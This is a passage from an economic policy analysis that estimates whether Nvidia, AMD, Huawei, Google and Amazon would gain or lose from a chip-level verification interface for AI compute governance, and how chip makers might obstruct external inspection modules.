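- a stricter US law would cut their AI chip revenue by 5%, and the interface makes that law 10 percentage points less likely each year;
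- the yearly chance of a large fine falls by 5 points, with a fine of $2 billion for Nvidia and $200 million for AMD;
- each maker loses 0.2% of its AI chip revenue to easier switching and another 0.2% to distrust, except that AMD, which has little lock-in to protect, loses nothing to switching.

If each company accepted alone, the results in millions of dollars a year would be:

| | Nvidia | AMD | Huawei |
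|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | +956 | +90 | 0 |
| Penalties avoided | +100 | +10 | 0 |
| Harsher rule avoided | +1,610 | +46 | 0 |
| Engineering | −628 | −88 | −142 |
| Switching | −644 | 0 | −10 |
| Distrust | −644 | −18 | −58 |
| **Result** | **+750** | **+40** | **−210** |

The figures are this precise only so that the columns add up. Any result could easily be wrong by several times its size.

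### Nvidia

Nvidia's data-centre revenue runs at about $430 billion a year. If distrust cost Nvidia 0.2% of that, it would lose $861 million in sales and, at a gross margin of 74.8%, $644 million in gross profit. A stricter law would cost it 5% of that revenue, or $21.5 billion. That is about a ninth of Nvidia's annual sales to smaller clouds, industry and other enterprises, the group where diversion is most likely.

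The $750 million result is about a quarter of 1% of the $310 billion a year that Nvidia currently earns in operating income. On these assumptions the company is close to indifferent, and small changes would reverse the answer. Nvidia would refuse if distrust cost it more than 0.43% of its sales, if the interface cost more than $225 per chip, or, narrowly, if the interface made the stricter law 5 percentage points less likely instead of 10. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports a forecast gross margin of 71–72% for the next quarter, which would lower the result without reversing it.

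Nvidia's main reason to accept the interface is therefore fear of a worse law. Without that threat, it would lose $860 million a year by accepting. The timing of its decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory also suggests that it is responding to the threat.

Beijing's reaction is harder to quantify. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Huang's statement that Nvidia's share there had fallen to zero. IDC may be counting weaker cards that need no US licence. If so, and if they sell for around $10,000 each, Nvidia still sells about $13.6 billion of them a year in China at that rate. Losing about 7% of those sales because Beijing disliked the interface would cancel the whole gain.

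Scarcity has the opposite effect, because when Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, another buyer replaces any customer who leaves. The losses from switching and distrust may then be close to zero, and the result would be about $2 billion a year. Nvidia therefore has less to lose from an interface now than it would in a glut. It evidently expects strong demand to last for a while, since it raised its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion in its latest report.

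### AMD

凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026) gives AMD's gross margin as 54% and its third-quarter data-centre revenue as $8.55 billion. That revenue includes ordinary server processors, so the calculation assumes that half of it comes from AI accelerators, or about $17 billion a year, and that AMD sells 600,000 of them.

AMD's small gain depends mostly on whether sales in China reopen. If the chance of that is below 11%, AMD loses by accepting the interface. AMD also spreads its fixed costs over fewer chips than Nvidia, so the interface costs AMD about $146 per chip in total and Nvidia about $105.

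AMD would probably lose little by disclosing where its chips are. Its biggest systems go to a few customers, and AMD plans the sites with them years ahead. When asked in November whether customers would have enough land and money for roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD equipment in 2027, Su said, "we know where the GPUs are going", according to Kovar. That remark also makes it harder for AMD to claim it didn't know where those chips were if some go missing.

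AMD would do better by refusing the interface while Nvidia accepts it than by accepting it. If half of the customers who left Nvidia over inspections bought from AMD instead, AMD would gain about $430 million in sales and $232 million in profit. That is nearly six times what it would gain by accepting alone. Nvidia would anticipate this and have good reason to refuse until AMD was bound too.

### Huawei

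Huawei expected about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, according to Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators in the first half of the year. Doubling that gives 1.14 million chips for the full year, or about $10,500 of revenue per chip. Revenue may be higher, because Huawei later raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%, according to The Straits Times. Huawei does not publish a margin for these chips, so the calculation assumes 40%.

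All three of Huawei's possible gains are zero in the base case. Huawei is already under US sanctions, so the interface would not protect it from any new American penalty. It also has no chips to spare for a new export market, and Epoch AI (2026) found no evidence of significant Ascend sales outside China. The distrust figure mostly reflects the risk of losing suppliers rather than customers. It is based on an assumed 5% chance each year that inspections scare off a supplier and reduce Huawei's output by a fifth.

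Exports would reverse the result once Huawei had chips to spare. That would take about $525 million a year in extra sales that depended on inspection, or 50,000 chips. This is less than a third of the 160,000 that DeepSeek plans to install at one data centre in Inner Mongolia. The US government would still have to withdraw its warning to Ascend buyers.

Sources disagree on how close Huawei is to that point. IDC put its share of the Chinese market at 28%, behind Nvidia's, but Huawei's Eric Xu says Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's there, according to ServerNews. Xu has an interest in saying so, though sales may also have shifted since June.

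### If the same rule binds every maker

If the same rule applies to every chip maker, three of the assumptions change. Customers who dislike inspection can no longer avoid it by switching suppliers, so suppose that losses from distrustful customers fall by three-quarters. Because all makers face the same new cost, they can pass some of it on, so suppose buyers pay half. Nvidia's disclosures now help AMD, so suppose AMD wins half of the $861 million in sales that Nvidia loses to easier switching.

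The rule might also allow Nvidia's chips to pass inspection in China, where they would compete with Huawei's. A 20% chance of reopening $9.6 billion in Nvidia sales amounts to an expected $1.9 billion. If a quarter of that came at Huawei's expense, Huawei's expected loss would be $192 million in profit.

| Result in $ million a year | Accepts alone | All makers bound | What would reverse the second result |
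|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | +750 | +1,550 | An interface that cost more than about $620 per chip |
| AMD | +40 | +330 | An interface that cost more than about $1,200 per chip |
| Huawei | −210 | −320 | About $800 million of exports that depended on inspection |

Both American companies do better under a common rule, and small changes in the assumptions no longer determine whether they gain or lose. AMD gains even if it wins no customers from Nvidia. The rule also prevents AMD from staying out, which is the effect Nvidia would want most.

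Huawei does worse, because the rule clears its main competitor. While Huawei can sell every chip it makes, the competition doesn't reduce its sales, and it loses only about $130 million. It would lose more once Chinese production caught up with demand, but by then it would also have export sales that could offset the loss. In either case, Beijing could cover the loss with a subsidy that is small compared with its spending on domestic chips. Whether China joins will therefore depend much more on security policy than on Huawei's finances.

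### Google and Amazon

Google and Amazon design AI chips mainly for their own data centres. Google's are called tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon's main line is Trainium. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly in TPUs.

Cloud providers already collect much of what an inspector would want. According to Ansari, they record the type of chip, the hours each customer uses, how the chips are connected, how much power they draw and the network traffic. They need this information for billing and catching fraud. A 2023 US executive order built on these records by requiring reports on clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that such reporting is workable, though nobody had tested whether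 the reports would be accurate if a company wanted to cheat.

An interface would add signatures that outsiders could check. It would also require Google to share its records, which is the larger concession. Google's competitors currently rely on estimates like Epoch AI's. Signed reports would give inspectors the exact number of TPUs, their locations and how heavily they were used. If the reports leaked, Microsoft or a foreign intelligence service planning sabotage could get the same information.

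The reports could expose customers too. In tests that Ansari cites, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using only measurements such as power, network traffic and memory use. Anyone holding a cloud company's records could probably tell when a large customer had started a training run and how big it was. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has about $400 billion of computing commitments tied to TPUs, and Anthropic would not want OpenAI to see its training schedule.

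These companies worry much less about customers switching. A customer who rents a TPU pays for Google's cloud, and a verification interface does not move that customer's software or data to another cloud. Google and Amazon also buy many Nvidia chips, so anything that weakened Nvidia's lock-in would help them as buyers.

Google's position is changing, however. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that Google has started selling TPUs for customers' own sites while keeping most for itself. By October, its cloud division called these sales "a meaningful contributor" to growth (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). OpenAI plans to buy TPUs, and Oracle will rent them out. Google cannot use its own billing system to monitor a TPU in Oracle's building, so as it sells more chips, it takes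 on Nvidia's problems with diversion and liability, and its incentives will move closer to Nvidia's.

For Google, the realistic alternative to an interface is probably more inspectors in its buildings. Its cloud revenue was $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $123 billion a year, although this includes services that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose that exposure drove away 1% of this revenue at a profit margin of 30%, and that Google put a $100 block into 3 million chips a year:

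$368 million + $300 million = $668 million

That is about 0.54% of yearly cloud revenue, or two days' worth. An idle data centre saves little except electricity, so Google would be better off with the interface if physical inspections would otherwise stop its machines for more than about two days a year. The same reasoning applies to Amazon. Both companies should care more about who can read the reports and how much detail they contain than about the price of the hardware.

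### Three designs compared

The base case assumes a common block inside every chip. A maker could instead build its own block, or an outside company could supply an external module.

| | Own on-die block | Common block in every chip | External module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Keeps control and its lead with US regulators, but China would reject it | Shares control, and could reopen some sales | Keeps most firmware closed, but may displace Nvidia's own network cards |
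| AMD | Expensive per chip, and regulators may already know Nvidia's | Cheapest, and similar to its Caliptra commitment | Acceptable if someone else pays |
| Huawei | Easiest to get past Beijing, but the US would reject it | Needs Chinese algorithms and a design its factories can make | Protects firmware, but could slow UnifiedBus or expose its traffic |
| Google and Amazon | Easy to build, since they control chip and building | Spares them a different system for each supplier | Must fit their custom racks, and puts outside equipment in their buildings |

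Nvidia's choice between the two kinds of block depends on how likely it thinks it is to sell in China again. With its own block it would disclose less, and we assume this would save the whole $644 million that it would otherwise lose to switching. But it would also give up the $956 million of expected market access, because Chinese inspectors would not accept Nvidia's word about its own chips. Its net gain would fall from $750 million to about $440 million. Its own block would be the better choice if Nvidia put its chance of selling in China again below about 13%. After the events of 2025 and 2026, its managers may well put it lower than that.

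A maker that builds its own block will also be tempted to choose the cheapest way of measuring. Ansari compares three ways to measure a chip's computation and considers adapting its existing performance counters the least expensive but also the weakest against cheating. The second way, spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, gives redundancy but leaves each block physically exposed. The third, a single guarded processor, is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure, and engineers do not yet know how much it would slow the chip. Ansari suggests counters for domestic rules in the near term and the guarded processor where more assurance is needed. If the choice were Nvidia's, it would presumably offer the counters for both.

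Google may find its own block the easiest of the three designs. In November 2026 it introduced a TPU system that protects sensitive data during processing, according to EconoTimes' *Google Adds Two TPU Systems for Sensitive Data and Large AI Workloads* (2026). Such a system has to prove to customers what it is running, and Google could offer that proof to inspectors too. However, a rival state would object to Google's block as much as to Nvidia's.

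The effect of an external module on a chip maker depends most on who pays for it. At $1,000 per chip, modules for 6 million chips would cost $6 billion a year, which would turn Nvidia's result into a loss of about $4.7 billion if Nvidia paid. But the module attaches to a server the customer already owns, so the operator or a treaty body could buy it. The maker would then pay almost nothing, and its remaining worries would mostly be about what the module could read.

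### Proceeding without a maker's help

Governments may not need the chip makers' agreement to start with modules. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Agreements with these five companies would therefore cover most of the world's capacity, but almost none of China's.

Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the module in place of the network card, in a spare expansion slot, or in place of the small controller that manages the server. Each tray in one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks has eight slots for storage drives, and operators may not fill them all. An attacker can disconnect an added part more easily than one inside the chip, so inspectors would also have to seal the machine.

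A chip maker that objected to the module could still obstruct it in several ways. No chip maker is known to have done so, and each of these actions could also have an innocent explanation.

**Warranties.** The maker could refuse to repair or replace any accelerator in a server that contained unapproved hardware. If an operator has 100,000 accelerators, 5% fail each year, and a replacement costs $50,000, it would pay $250 million a year without the warranty, so it would probably remove the modules. The Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, a US law of 1975, limits such conditions, but only for consumer products. The maker would have a fair argument in some cases, because a sealed enclosure can trap heat or keep technicians away from a failing part.

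**Firmware updates.** A module can read the chip's memory only if the firmware allows it. The maker could withdraw this access in an update that also fixed a serious security flaw. Operators would have to install the update, and rollback protection would stop them from returning to the earlier version. Nvidia's confidential computing mode already blocks such reading for a legitimate reason. Petrie and Aarne think Nvidia may have to change this anyway to make the mode work efficiently across many servers. If it did, the module would gain access that Nvidia never meant to give inspectors.

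**Closed documentation.** Without a chip's documentation, outside engineers have to work out by experiment where the chip keeps its data and what its signals mean. If this took nine months for each new generation, and the chips stayed at the frontier for three years, inspectors would miss a quarter of that period, probably the most important one, because developers tend to put their largest projects on their newest machines. A maker could cause this delay just by staying silent, so it would be the hardest kind of obstruction to prove.

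While chips are scarce, the maker decides which customers get them first. It could put customers who installed verification modules at the back of the queue without giving a reason. A cloud company waiting for $10 billion of hardware might decide not to install the modules because of that risk.

A passive module on the network is the least exposed to these tactics because it needs no access to memory and the chip maker cannot easily change a published Ethernet standard on its own. Like other outside checks, it provides less detailed evidence and requires tighter control of the building.

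Obstruction could also cost the maker more than it saved. In the base case, each percentage point added to the yearly chance of a stricter law costs Nvidia about $161 million. If five of its largest customers and several governments recognised a warranty clause as sabotage, that chance could easily rise by more than a point.
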